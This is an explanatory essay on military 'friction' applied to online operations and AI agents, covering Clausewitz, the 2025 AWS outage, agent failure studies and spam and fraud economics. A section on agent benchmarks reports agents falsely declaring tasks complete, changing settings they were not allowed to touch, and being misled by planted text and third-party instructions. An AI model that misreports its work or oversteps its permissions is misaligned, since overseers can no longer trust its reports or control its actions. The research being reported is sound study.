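# Does friction online come from opponents or from the digital medium?

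## What Clausewitz meant by friction, and where the enemy fits

In military theory, friction is the sum of the unforeseen difficulties that make a plan work less well in practice than on paper. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) gave the word this meaning in a manuscript on war that his widow published after his death. Soldiers still use it, often in the phrase "fog and friction". Writers on computer security have borrowed it for what goes wrong when people try to operate on someone else's network.

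Plans that people carry out online can stall or fail because of the medium, meaning the bugs, outages and complexity of digital systems, as when software crashes, a connection drops or a web form changes overnight. They can also fail because people work against them, as when a bank's fraud team freezes a payment or a company's defenders throw an intruder out. Which cause matters more affects what we should expect from AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. If bugs and complexity cause most failures, a more capable agent should avoid many of them by making fewer mistakes, whereas opponents can respond to whatever the agent tries.

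### Friction in Book I

Near the start of his chapter on friction in *On War*, Clausewitz writes, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He first illustrates this with a civilian traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of his day's journey before night, four or five leagues on a good road, with hired horses changed at each station. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or bad ones. He then meets hills, poor roads and darkness, and is glad to reach some miserable lodging. The trouble comes from ordinary mishaps adding up, and nobody could have planned for them all.

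A commander also has to deal with the size of his army, a difficulty the traveller does not have. A battalion consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay, although in theory discipline holds the battalion together and its commander simply carries out his orders. Clausewitz argues that friction occurs throughout an army, rather than at a few points as in a machine, and that it is everywhere in contact with chance. Fog keeps a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. Rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, and cavalry gets stuck in heavy ground. He compares acting in war to walking in water, where even the most natural movement becomes clumsy. A general should know about friction so that he can overcome it where possible and not expect a precision that it rules out. A commander with a strong will can force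 a way through, but doing so wears out the army as well.

The enemy does nothing in any of these examples, though fog may hide him. Clausewitz comes closest to discussing hostile action in this chapter when he says that danger and physical exertion worsen friction so much that they may count as its greatest causes. Danger in war comes largely from the enemy's weapons, so he does contribute to friction, but through the fear he causes rather than through countermoves.

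The term's earlier history fits this. *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (Watts, 2004) traces it to a letter of September 1806, in which Clausewitz worried that his mentor Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a gifted staff officer, was putting his energy into disputes with colleagues. The Prussian army then had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. Less than three weeks after the letter, France destroyed that army at Jena and Auerstädt. Friction thus began as a word for trouble with one's own side. By 1812 Clausewitz had expanded the idea into a list of eight sources of friction, written for the Prussian crown prince. The list includes rumours, supply problems, an army weaker than its strength on paper, and poor knowledge of the enemy, so the enemy again appears as something the commander knows too little about.

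### An enemy who reacts

Clausewitz discusses the enemy's countermoves separately from friction, in Book II. There he asks whether war is an art or a science and decides that it is neither. The mechanical arts work on inanimate matter, and the fine arts work on human minds and feelings, which are alive but passive. War acts on "a living and reacting force", so the kind of law that holds for dead matter misleads anyone who applies it to war. He thought war was more like business competition than like any art.

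The preceding chapter makes the same point in more practical terms. Clausewitz complains that earlier theorists looked at only one side's activity, although each side constantly affects the other. He says this reciprocal action by its nature works against any regular plan. He then treats the uncertainty of information under a separate heading, as a different peculiarity of war. This arrangement suggests that a reacting enemy and unreliable conditions are two separate difficulties, although the passage on reaction also mentions the accidents that so often thwart a plan. The arrangement is also limited evidence, since by Watts's account Clausewitz regarded only one of the manuscript's 125 chapters as finished.

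A small mathematical model suggests that reaction deserves separate treatment whatever the text intended. Watts describes work that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa did at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, in 1991. Two armies, Blue and Red, wear each other down step by step according to two equations, where B and R are the numbers of troops left after step n:

B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

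R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

Each Blue soldier therefore does four times as much damage as each Red one. Both sides can call in up to five blocks of 300 reinforcements, which arrive 70 steps later. They call for them when their own losses or the ratio of forces crosses a set threshold, and they withdraw if things get worse still. The model doesn't include weather, luck or breakdowns.

When Blue starts with 830 troops, the results are sensible, with Blue winning until Red's starting strength reaches about 2,700 and Red winning from there on. When Blue starts with 500, the winner flips back and forth as Red's starting strength increases, so that Red wins one battle with as few as 884 troops and loses another with as many as 1,623. The erratic behaviour generally disappeared once the researchers scripted the reinforcements in advance, instead of letting them depend on the state of the battle. The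 researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions about real war, with good reason, since nobody in the model is trying to outwit anybody. But the model does show that plans can go wrong without any malfunction, simply because decisions depend on how the fight is going.

### Does enemy action count as friction?

Later writers disagree about whether the word should cover any of this. *Clausewitz in Space* (2022), by Randall Carlson, a colonel in the US Space Force, and Ron Gurantz of the US Army War College, takes the narrow view. It defines friction as anything besides enemy action that unexpectedly impedes the planned use of military power. One of its examples is the magnetic storm that caused SpaceX to lose 40 small satellites.

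Carlson and Gurantz separate friction from enemy action, but that boundary is hard to maintain. One of their four sources of friction is poor intelligence about objects in space. Their example is a Russian satellite that American analysts believed they understood until it released two smaller ones in 2017. Carlson and Gurantz say Russia had managed to spoof the first American analysis. If so, their example of friction involves deception by an adversary.

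American military doctrine, by contrast, mostly counts the enemy as a source of friction. The U.S. Marine Corps' warfighting manual, *FMFM 1*, gives effective enemy fire as an example of physical friction and lists enemy action among the external causes, along with terrain, weather and chance. Marine Corps University gives students much the same list.

The most developed case for the broad view is Watts's. He starts from an ambiguity in *On War*, where "friction" sometimes means the whole gap between real war and war on paper, and sometimes only the resistance inside one's own forces. Taking the wider sense, he arrives at eight sources:

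- danger
- physical exertion
- uncertain or faulty information
- resistance within one's own forces
- chance events
- physical and political limits on the use of force
- unpredictability that stems from interaction with the enemy
- a poor fit between ends and means

Watts grants that his reading goes well beyond the usual ones, and offers it as closer to what Clausewitz might have reached with more time to revise, which is a guess no one can check. He also takes up the objection that a concept covering so much of war is too imprecise to be much help in analysing it. He responds by regrouping the sources of friction under human limits, scattered information and the tendency of small differences in combat to grow into large ones. In doing so, he more or less admits that the general concept needs to be broken down before it is useful.

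John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became an influential theorist of conflict, objected in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz wanted only to overcome his own friction and never asked how to magnify the adversary's. Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, quotes these notes and argues that Boyd treated friction as an object when it is a condition. She takes friction to describe how a person's plans relate to that person's actions in a setting that hinders them. An adversary can create more danger, uncertainty and confusion, but cannot use friction itself as a weapon. She adds that a commander who is unsure of his own forces can hardly be sure of his effect on someone else's, so he should reduce his own friction first.

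This is a persuasive reading of Clausewitz, and her advice is sensible, but Boyd's practical point still holds. If an opponent can create more danger and uncertainty, they can make a plan fall further short, whatever we call the result. Watts sides with Boyd here, noting that *On War* touches on the enemy's friction in a few places but never develops the idea.

The answer therefore depends largely on how friction is defined. The narrow reading excludes anything adversaries cause, so the statement that friction comes from adversaries contradicts itself. On the broad reading, the statement is a factual claim that evidence can support or undermine, and it may be true of one operation and false of another. The broad reading is more useful for a question about causes because it does not decide the answer in advance.

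Air combat provides an example of such evidence. By 1979 the US Air Force had results from two large trials of fighter aircraft and missiles. Watts reports that an officer who worked on the data found that, in one trial, small advantages in equipment tended to disappear as the opposing pilots adapted. In the other, human interactions influenced the outcome five times as much as variables such as the ratio of forces. The first finding is clearer evidence that opponents matter, because "human interactions" presumably includes confusion among pilots on the same side.

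### Obstacles and friction on a network

Matthew Monte applied the concept to computer intrusions in his book *Network Attacks and Exploitation*. In the chapter *Attacker Frictions*, he argues that it fits because intrusions involve opposing sides with different resources and experience, and because the systems between them are complex enough to behave unpredictably. Some frictions recur often enough to plan for, but Monte first separates friction from obstacles, a distinction that Clausewitz only implied. An obstacle is a difficulty that an attacker can predict and avoid through careful planning. A firewall (a filter that blocks unwanted network traffic) is an obstacle because an attacker can foresee and test its effects, while a change in the firewall's rules is friction, especially when it comes without warning.

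Monte's distinction between what a planner could and could not have known does not separate opponents from other sources of friction. An administrator may change the rules because the yearly cleanup falls on that day, or because she has noticed an intruder. The two changes look identical from outside at the time, but an administrator who noticed the intruder will probably change the rules again when he tries another way in, while one who was only cleaning up will not. The damage alone is seldom enough to identify the cause. Carlson and Gurantz run into the same difficulty in orbit, where friction can have many of the same effects as an attack.

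### Four categories

To sort the difficulties an online plan meets, we therefore have to ask who caused each one and whether that person was responding to the plan. The four working categories below do this, though Clausewitz, Watts and Monte don't use them. The example is someone who tries to open a seller's account with an online shop on a Friday evening.

| Category | Meaning | In the example |
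|---|---|---|
| Technical friction | Difficulty from the medium, or from one's own tools and mistakes | The upload page times out, or the applicant mistypes a bank account number |
| Incidental friction | Difficulty from people acting for their own reasons, with no opponent in mind | The shop's developers release a new version of the form, and the half-finished application disappears |
| Fixed defence | A barrier that someone built against opponents and that does not change during the operation | The shop requires a photo of an identity card from every new seller |
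| Strategic friction | Difficulty from an opponent who observes the operation and responds to it | A fraud analyst finds the application odd, asks for a video call, and then asks for more papers because of what she hears |

The analyst counts as an opponent even if the applicant is honest, because she is trying to stop what she believes is fraud and her next step depends on what he did last.

Fixed defences are hard to classify. Opponents create them, but during an operation they behave much like the medium, because an attacker can study them and they will be the same tomorrow. A login page that locks after three wrong passwords is also a fixed defence, since its rule doesn't change even though its effect depends on what the user types. A fixed defence that the planner knows about is one of Monte's obstacles and, strictly speaking, not friction, but one that he has missed can ruin the plan.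 Counting fixed defences as the work of opponents makes it much easier to conclude that opponents do most of the damage. The narrower and more interesting claim is about strategic friction alone.

One question about plans carried out online is which kind of friction does the most damage. Clausewitz doubted that anyone could measure friction's effects, because they are largely due to chance. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* describes how the American analyst Trevor Dupuy tried anyway. A company of 200 soldiers is about seven times as exposed to enemy fire as an army group of 100,000, but in intensive combat its casualty rate can be up to seventy times as high. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which reduces the effectiveness of weapons more in large forces than in small ones. But that factor includes every cause other than exposure, from enemy action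 to mud. Separating the enemy's effect from the rest requires comparing cases or tests in which an opponent is responding with others in which none is.

Whether a much more intelligent agent, and an AI system in particular, would clear away technical friction more easily than strategic friction depends on how far its opponents can keep pace. Watts reports a suggestive case from the 1990s, when American F-15 fighters received a data link that showed each pilot where friends and enemies were and who was already aiming at whom. They beat similar fighters without the link by four to one or better. Watts expected that once an adversary fielded a comparable system, any remaining advantage would come from the skill of the pilots. A software bug doesn't adapt when someone fixes it, so an agent clever enough to fix one keeps the gain.

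## What goes wrong online when nobody is opposing you

Computers recover from small faults far more easily than Clausewitz's armies could. A program can copy a file exactly any number of times. A computer sending data over a network splits the data into packets and adds a checksum to each, a number calculated from the packet's contents. The receiving computer repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the numbers differ. The sender gets no acknowledgement, so it sends the packet again. Backups limit larger losses, so someone who backed up a document an hour ago can lose at most an hour of work. People online can often go back to an earlier point and try again, whereas Clausewitz's traveller couldn't return to the previous station and set out again in daylight with rested horses.

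### What retries can do

Cheap retries matter most in long plans. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each step fails 5% of the time, and every step has to work. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

So the plan fails more than nine times in ten, although each step is fairly reliable. Now allow two retries per step, and assume that each attempt fails independently of the others. A step then fails only if three attempts in a row fail, which happens with probability 0.05³ = 0.000125. The chance for the whole plan becomes

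(1 − 0.000125)^50 ≈ 0.99

A single retry per step would raise the plan's chance of success to about 88%. Most steps work the first time, so allowing two retries per step adds fewer than three attempts on average over the whole plan. Retries are riskier when a defender is watching, since he may notice them.

Researchers who test AI agents rely on the fact that temporary failures often clear up on a retry. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026), a study of agents that set up engineering simulations, automatic retries handled temporary infrastructure failures before the researchers counted any results.

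### When trying again does not help

The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, that someone notices each failure, and that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind.

Some faults come back on every attempt. If one in five of the failures in the example is like this, 1% of steps fail no matter how often anyone retries them, and the plan's chance of success can't exceed 0.99^50, or about 61%. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes such a case among AI agents that run machine-learning experiments. In one run of 30 iterations, 11 in a row failed before a human stepped in. The evaluation program could not process an enlarged batch of data within its 600-second limit. The agents needed to diagnose the fault, and a more capable agent might have done so.

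Unnoticed errors have the same effect, because nobody retries them. If one failure in five goes undetected, the ceiling is again 61%. Checksums don't catch a wrong figure that somebody typed in, because the network delivers it exactly as typed. Likewise, backing up a file that is already damaged copies the damage too.

Retrying a step is dangerous when it can't be undone. If a payment page crashes after the bank has taken the money, you may pay twice if you press the button again. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, reproduced this situation in simulated apps. They made a required action return an error that didn't show whether the action had taken effect, so the agent had to check before trying again. Weaker models failed 34% of the tasks they had passed without the fault.

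Stronger models had the most trouble with a different hazard, instructions from someone other than the user. In one task, the user has chosen a new password and a contact emails to suggest another. This is incidental friction, and it made the strongest group fail 55% of the tasks they had previously passed. Lia and Dipta also combined these hazards with two others, including hostile text planted in a record. Retrying helps little when the same hazards are present each time. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the best of the four was still worse than a single attempt in the clean version. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 44% with the hazards and 93% without them.

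### The AWS outage of October 2025

All three difficulties appeared in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies. According to AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began in the Northern Virginia region shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October and lasted about fourteen and a half hours.

The failure started with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find DynamoDB through the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into the numeric addresses of computers. One AWS program plans which addresses to list, and three independent copies of a second program apply those plans. That night one copy was running unusually late. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main domain name, another copy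 had applied a newer plan, which the late copy replaced with its old one. The other copy was by then deleting outdated plans, and it deleted the one that had just come into force. This left DynamoDB's main domain name with no numeric addresses. It also left the records in a state that none of the copies could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand.

AWS had set up several copies so that the failure of one wouldn't matter. The fault lay in the timing between two of them, neither of which had crashed.

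Engineers restored the records by 2:25 a.m., but by then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software has to renew a lease on each physical server every few minutes, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB returned, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out before the software could finish them. The software queued more attempts, which added to the backlog, until it was making no progress. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the software, and all servers had leases again by 5:28 a.m.

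New virtual machines could then start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. The delay caused automatic health checks to fail on working equipment. The load balancers, which ran these checks and spread traffic across machines, removed the equipment from service, restored it when the next check succeeded, and then removed it again.

As a safeguard, AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid data, so the bypass never took effect and the site shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

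heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the outage crippled the messaging service Signal for hours. AWS said that no attacker was involved and that the automated parts of its system had reacted to each other. The two armies in the Rand model react to each other in much the same way, so reactions alone don't prove that there is an opponent.

The outage is strong evidence against treating the medium as nearly frictionless, because a single fault made thousands of separate attempts fail together and the retries slowed the recovery. But the usual remedies worked for some customers. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still reach them. Many plans could wait a day. AWS switched off the faulty automation worldwide and promised to fix the timing error before using it again.

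### How AI agents fail at ordinary work

We can't judge from one outage how often the medium causes problems. Failure analyses of AI agents are more useful, because researchers can read the record of each run and look for where it went wrong.

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined 170 failed agent runs on tasks such as handling shop orders, diagnosing faults in cloud services and finding information on the web. In each run, annotators marked the first failure from which the agent never recovered and assigned it one of nine causes. The breakdown below groups those causes. The published percentages account for 169 of the 170 runs.

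| What stopped the run | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own errors, such as misreading a tool's output or departing from the plan | 124 | 73% |
| An incomplete request, or one that the agent had no tool for | 27 | 16% |
| Safety policies or access restrictions | 10 | 6% |
| A system or connection fault | 8 | 5% |

Access restrictions are mostly fixed defences. The other rows cover technical friction, where the agent's errors outnumber the medium's faults by about fifteen to one.

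That ratio probably understates the medium's part. The table leaves out dropped connections that the agent recovered from. Six of the eight system faults came from one set of 42 runs, in which agents diagnosed incidents in production cloud services, so live systems may be less reliable than test environments. Some of the runs also used GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models by 2026. As agents make fewer mistakes of their own, the medium should account for a larger share of failures.

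*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure. Across three sets of tasks, agents met at least one barrier in their surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. This figure includes every failed task where a barrier was present, whether or not it caused the failure. On two of the three sets, agents broke an explicit instruction in their final answer in over 60% of failed tasks, and a single run could count towards both figures.

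Some of these barriers are deliberate. Kapoor and colleagues include CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. *BrowserArena* (2025), a study of agents on the live web, singled out three failure modes, including CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners. Because a CAPTCHA is a fixed defence, it can obstruct an agent even on a harmless errand.

Researchers can also make the medium look better than it is by leaving its faults out of their counts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) analyzed results from Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The analysis excluded the roughly 27% of trials lost to crashed test environments, interruptions at the model's provider, login errors and similar faults. Researchers can rerun such trials, as they can when a dropped connection ends a run in a cyber range test (a trial of attackers and defenders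 on a simulated network), but every one of these faults would have affected someone with a deadline.

Incidental friction also affects tests of agents. Buchanan, Linderman and Re point out in *Benchmarks as Software* that test environments drift as the outside software they depend on changes. They found defects of various kinds in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After they fixed them, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, so some of the agents' apparent failures were due to faults in the test.

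The clearest way to separate the medium's effects from the agent's is to remove the medium's faults and see what improves. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different allowances of computing resources. Under the strictest limits, infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. Tripling the allowance cut this to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. With no cap, the success rate was 6 percentage points higher than under the strictest limits. Anthropic attributes much of that gain to the agent being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory. For the latest version of the tasks, the organisers of Terminal-Bench raised the time limit to eight hours, and leading models now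 rarely or never run out of time. Paying for more computing could therefore remove much of the medium's friction in these tests.

The agents' own errors have proved harder to remove. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents on 108 long office and design tasks, and the best agent at the time completed 20.6% of them. Agents lost track of requirements, worked from outdated information and failed to check their results. Recovering from mistakes and repairing them took up less than 7% of their effort. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks in professional engineering software. In most failed runs, the agent either reached the turn limit or declared the job complete when its files did not pass the checks.

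*Incident-Arena* (2026) found the same pattern when agents had to repair a running service. In 756 of 1,948 failures, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its permitted limits. In 448 failures, some of which were also among the 756, the agent changed a setting it was not allowed to touch. An agent that treats the task as finished won't try again, even if retrying would take little effort. Much of the friction in these tests therefore comes from the agents' own silent errors.

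The same failure can be attributed to a weak agent or an awkward system, depending on which one someone chooses to improve. One *OSWorld 2.0* task has a pop-up that keeps moving, so the close button is no longer where the agent saw it in a screenshot by the time it clicks. A person closes the pop-up easily. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) kept the same models and changed only the agents' surroundings, for example by having the system do sums and comparisons that agents had been getting wrong. Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average.

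Other failures clearly come from the medium. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) describes tasks that agents planned correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file. A more intelligent agent might find another way to get the information, if there is one, but it could not bring the website back.

### Monte's list of attacker frictions

Ordinary work has no opponent, so it can't show how friction divides up when there is one. Monte's book on computer intrusions lists seven kinds of friction that attackers meet, most of which fit the four categories.

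| Friction on Monte's list | Category | When it would be strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Technical friction | Never |
| Complexity | Technical friction | Never |
| Flawed attack tools | Technical friction | Never |
| Upgrades and updates | Incidental friction | An administrator updates a system because she has noticed the intruder |
| Other attackers | Incidental friction | A rival tries to push this attacker out |
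| The security community | Closest to fixed defence | Researchers investigate this attacker's own tools |
| Bad luck | Technical or incidental friction | Never |

A reader's published notes on the chapter explain several of these. Complexity hampers both attackers and administrators because a network with many different systems takes more time and knowledge to understand. A flawed tool may just stop working, but the worst flaw is a side effect that people notice, such as a computer that keeps crashing. An update can remove an attacker's access even though the people who released it have never heard of him.

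The security community is the hardest to classify. It includes Google's Project Zero, a team that finds software flaws so that vendors can fix them, and companies that release new ways of detecting intruders. They usually oppose attackers in general, not a particular one. A detection product already installed when an operation begins is a fixed defence. One added partway through changes the conditions, but not in response to that attacker, so it doesn't quite fit any of the four categories.

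None of the seven kinds of friction on Monte's list requires an opponent who watches the attacker and responds. That counts against the claim that opponents cause most friction, even in an activity where they certainly exist. But the list includes no estimate of how often each kind occurs or how much damage it does. The contents list reproduced in *Book Review* (2019) also shows that Monte gives the defender a separate chapter, much as Clausewitz discussed the reacting enemy apart from friction. The defender may therefore be missing from the list only because of how Monte divided his book.

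## How defenders, fraud teams and rivals create friction

Opponents create strategic friction through a repeating cycle. They observe what is happening, classify it as harmless or suspicious, respond, and learn from the result. Boyd, who wanted to magnify the adversary's friction, built his best-known theory on a similar cycle and thought the side that completed it faster had the advantage.

### A card payment, step by step

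When a thief types a stolen card number into an online shop, the shop sends the payment request through its own bank and a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a study of how sellers of counterfeit goods get paid, lists what the issuing bank can observe at that moment, including the size of the payment, the country of the shop's bank and the kind of goods on sale. The shop can pay to check the buyer's address against the bank's records, and it can compare the location of the buyer's internet connection with the delivery address.

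Software then classifies the payment, usually by scoring how likely it is to be fraud. Honest customers also buy unusual things from unusual places, and refusing them loses the shop a sale, so whoever sets the threshold for refusing payments has to accept some fraud. The bank or the shop approves the payment, refuses it or asks for more proof. The shop can still cancel an approved payment before the money moves, typically about a day later.

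The fraud team learns that it missed a fraudulent purchase when the cardholder finds the charge on her statement and disputes it. Card networks accept disputes many months after a purchase, so the team learns of some mistakes very late.

A shop that refuses every order from abroad has a fixed defence, and a thief can discover the rule by trial and error. If a fraud team learns from his attempts, retrying becomes less useful. Say a thief's first attempt has a 50% chance of working. With no one learning, three attempts give him

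1 − 0.5³ ≈ 0.88

Now assume that each failure teaches the fraud team enough to halve his chance next time. Three attempts then give him

1 − (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875) ≈ 0.67

However many times the thief tries, his chance of succeeding at least once never rises above about 71%. The halving is only an illustration, and a thief who learns faster than the fraud team could improve his chances with each attempt.

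Offenders do learn. Researchers worked with Twitter to suspend fake accounts in bulk, and right afterwards 90% of the fake accounts the researchers bought from sellers arrived already suspended. Two weeks later the figure was 50%, presumably because the sellers had changed how they created accounts.

Business rivals go through the same steps without anyone suspecting a crime. An airline that sees a competitor cut a fare can match it the same day, and the cut then wins fewer customers than the competitor planned.

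### How quickly defences react

Defences differ in how soon they react to an attempt and in how soon they change after a mistake. The times below are rough.

| Defence | Reaction to an attempt | Change after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Under a second | None until someone rewrites the rule |
| Fraud model that a team retrains | Under a second | Hours to months, depending on how soon the team learns which attempts were fraud |
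| Human investigator | Minutes to weeks, depending on the queue | Immediate, once the investigator sees the mistake |
| Outside institution, such as a bank | Days to months | Slow, because it may need evidence, a complaint or a new policy |

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) timed several reactions to spam from Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals controlled remotely. Both human customers and automated programs visited the advertised website, and some of the programs were apparently run by anti-spam researchers and companies. Almost 30% of the automated visits came within 20 seconds of the spam going out. Infected computers that were not yet on a widely used blacklist typically appeared there 1.5 hours after the researchers saw them receive spamming instructions. Several antivirus companies took a few days to develop signatures for a harmless program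 that the researchers had put on a fake site. These companies were therefore opposing people who had done nothing to their customers.

The slowest opponents can do criminals the most damage. McCoy and colleagues note that a criminal can replace a suspended domain name within minutes for a few dollars. If a bank closes his account, he may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and need weeks to find another bank. Fast and slow defences also work together, for example when a fraud model flags an order, an investigator connects it to twenty others, and a bank closes the account behind them all.

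### What a newcomer inherits

A fraud team trains its model on everyone's past attempts. Someone trying a trick for the first time may be the ten-thousandth person to try it, and the model will use the earlier attempts to score his before any person reviews it. Small shops can buy the same protection from companies that score orders for many shops.

The Storm measurements show that much of a defence can be in place before a spam campaign begins. Of 40,864 infected computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the blacklist at some point. More than three quarters of those were already listed when Kanich and colleagues first saw them receive orders to send spam, and had typically been listed for more than four days. A new campaign that used these computers was therefore sent from machines that were already blacklisted.

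To a newcomer, a blacklist is a fixed defence, although it exists only because defenders spent years responding to other people. We can distinguish it from strategic friction by asking what changed after the newcomer's operation began. An entry added the week before is part of the fixed defence, but one added 90 minutes after the first message is strategic friction, even though software added it.

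Defences built against earlier thieves also catch honest people. A customer who moves abroad and buys an expensive laptop on her first day there behaves much like those thieves, and the fraud model has no data on her intentions to distinguish her from them.

### From 350 million messages to 28 sales

*Spamalytics* is a rare study that follows a criminal plan through most of its stages. Kanich and colleagues ran eight of the machines that relayed orders within the Storm botnet and changed the links in some of the spam that passed through them. Recipients who clicked reached the researchers' copy of an online pharmacy, which looked and worked like the original until they pressed "Checkout" and got an error message. The researchers counted each attempt to check out as a sale, although they couldn't confirm that the customer would have paid.

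The pharmacy campaign ran for 26 days in March and April 2008.

| Stage | Number | Share of the last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | About 1 in 4 |
| Messages that reached an inbox | Unknown | Unknown |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

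The spammers needed about 12.4 million messages for each sale. Filters were one of several reasons the number was so high.

Three quarters of the spam messages failed before reaching a filter. Some failed because the addresses didn't exist, which is technical friction caused by errors in the spammers' own lists. Others failed because the receiving server refused the sender based on a blacklist. The published figures don't separate these two causes.

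The largest loss came between acceptance and a visit, and it combines the effects of filtering and lack of interest. The researchers could not count how many messages reached inboxes, but they had Storm send spam to their own test accounts. At Gmail, 0.00683% of the pharmacy messages reached the inbox. If every provider had filtered that well, only about 23,700 messages would have got through, and 44% of them would have had to produce a visit, which is implausible. A commercial filter at the researchers' university let through 0.131%. At that rate, about 455,000 messages would have reached inboxes and 2.3% would have led to a visit, close to the 2.15% average response that the researchers quote for advertising by post. With no filtering after acceptance, about 0.013% of the messages in inboxes would have led to a visit.

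Filters may have stopped more than 99% of the accepted messages, or far fewer. Most visitors probably had poorly protected mailboxes. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective defence and together had a lot of users. At Gmail, filters stopped nearly all the messages, while at the unprotected domains most people ignored them.

No filter was involved in the last stage. All 10,522 visits came from people who had clicked on the message, yet only one visit in 376 led to an attempted purchase. Some visitors may have distrusted the site or disliked the prices. They were acting for their own reasons, so this is incidental friction. It may not count as friction at all, since advertisers expect most people not to buy.

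Opponents mattered more to the spammers' profits than this last stage suggests. The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, but sending the spam at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages would have cost more than $25,000. The researchers concluded that the campaign probably made money only because Storm's operators sent the spam themselves. They estimated that the campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year across the whole network, before costs.

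The operators needed a network like Storm because defenders had countered earlier methods of sending spam. When mail servers began to block known senders, spammers moved to infected computers that had no record of sending spam. When filters began to recognise repeated text, spammers varied every message and sent more of them. Defenders had not stopped spam, but they had made it more expensive to send, and a count of lost messages leaves out that expense.

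### Three banks

Spammers also needed a way to collect money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined everything a seller needs after a customer clicks, to find where intervention would hurt most. Savage (2013), who worked on both studies, described such a bottleneck as the resource that affects profits most and costs the adversary most to replace.

The researchers collected almost a billion links from spam between August and October 2010 and traced the sites that sold medicines, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. Most sites belonged to one of 45 affiliate programmes or store brands. An affiliate programme runs the shops, takes the payments and pays spammers a commission for bringing in customers. The researchers then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of them, and the payment records showed which bank had received the money each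 time.

Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. This percentage is weighted by how much spam advertised each programme, and is based on the assumption that all of a programme's sites used the bank or banks identified through test purchases. It covers three kinds of goods over three months, not online crime in general.

Spammers' reliance on a few banks would not be enough to make those banks a good target. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but spammers could easily switch to another registrar.

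| Resource | Alternatives | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of infected computers | From about $30 a month for a host that ignores complaints |
| Merchant bank account | Few banks willing to take the risk | Setup fees and at least five days, often weeks |

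The researchers kept placing orders for four months afterwards. Several programmes changed banks, but nearly always to another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card-issuing banks should refuse payments to the banks on such a list. They argued that a few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts.

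Card networks and brand owners soon tried something similar. Visa tightened its rules in 2011, and that November some brand owners began making targeted complaints about the accounts that received money for counterfeits. According to Krebs on Security, a news site about online crime, the card network warns the seller's bank that it may be fined if it does not comply. This gives the bank its own reason to act against the seller.

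McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes over two years and attempted 676 purchases. A campaign by one large software company severely damaged the trade in pirated software paid for by card. Thirteen software programmes had shared four banks, and after the campaign began, those that survived spread across eleven others. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies had weaker effects, though some programmes closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that, on this evidence, brand owners might do more against such crime than stricter laws would.

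The software results don't isolate the effect of the complaints, because a Latvian bank that several of the programmes used disappeared at almost the same time in an unrelated banking crisis. Its disappearance was incidental friction, and it forced sellers to look for new accounts, as the complaints did.

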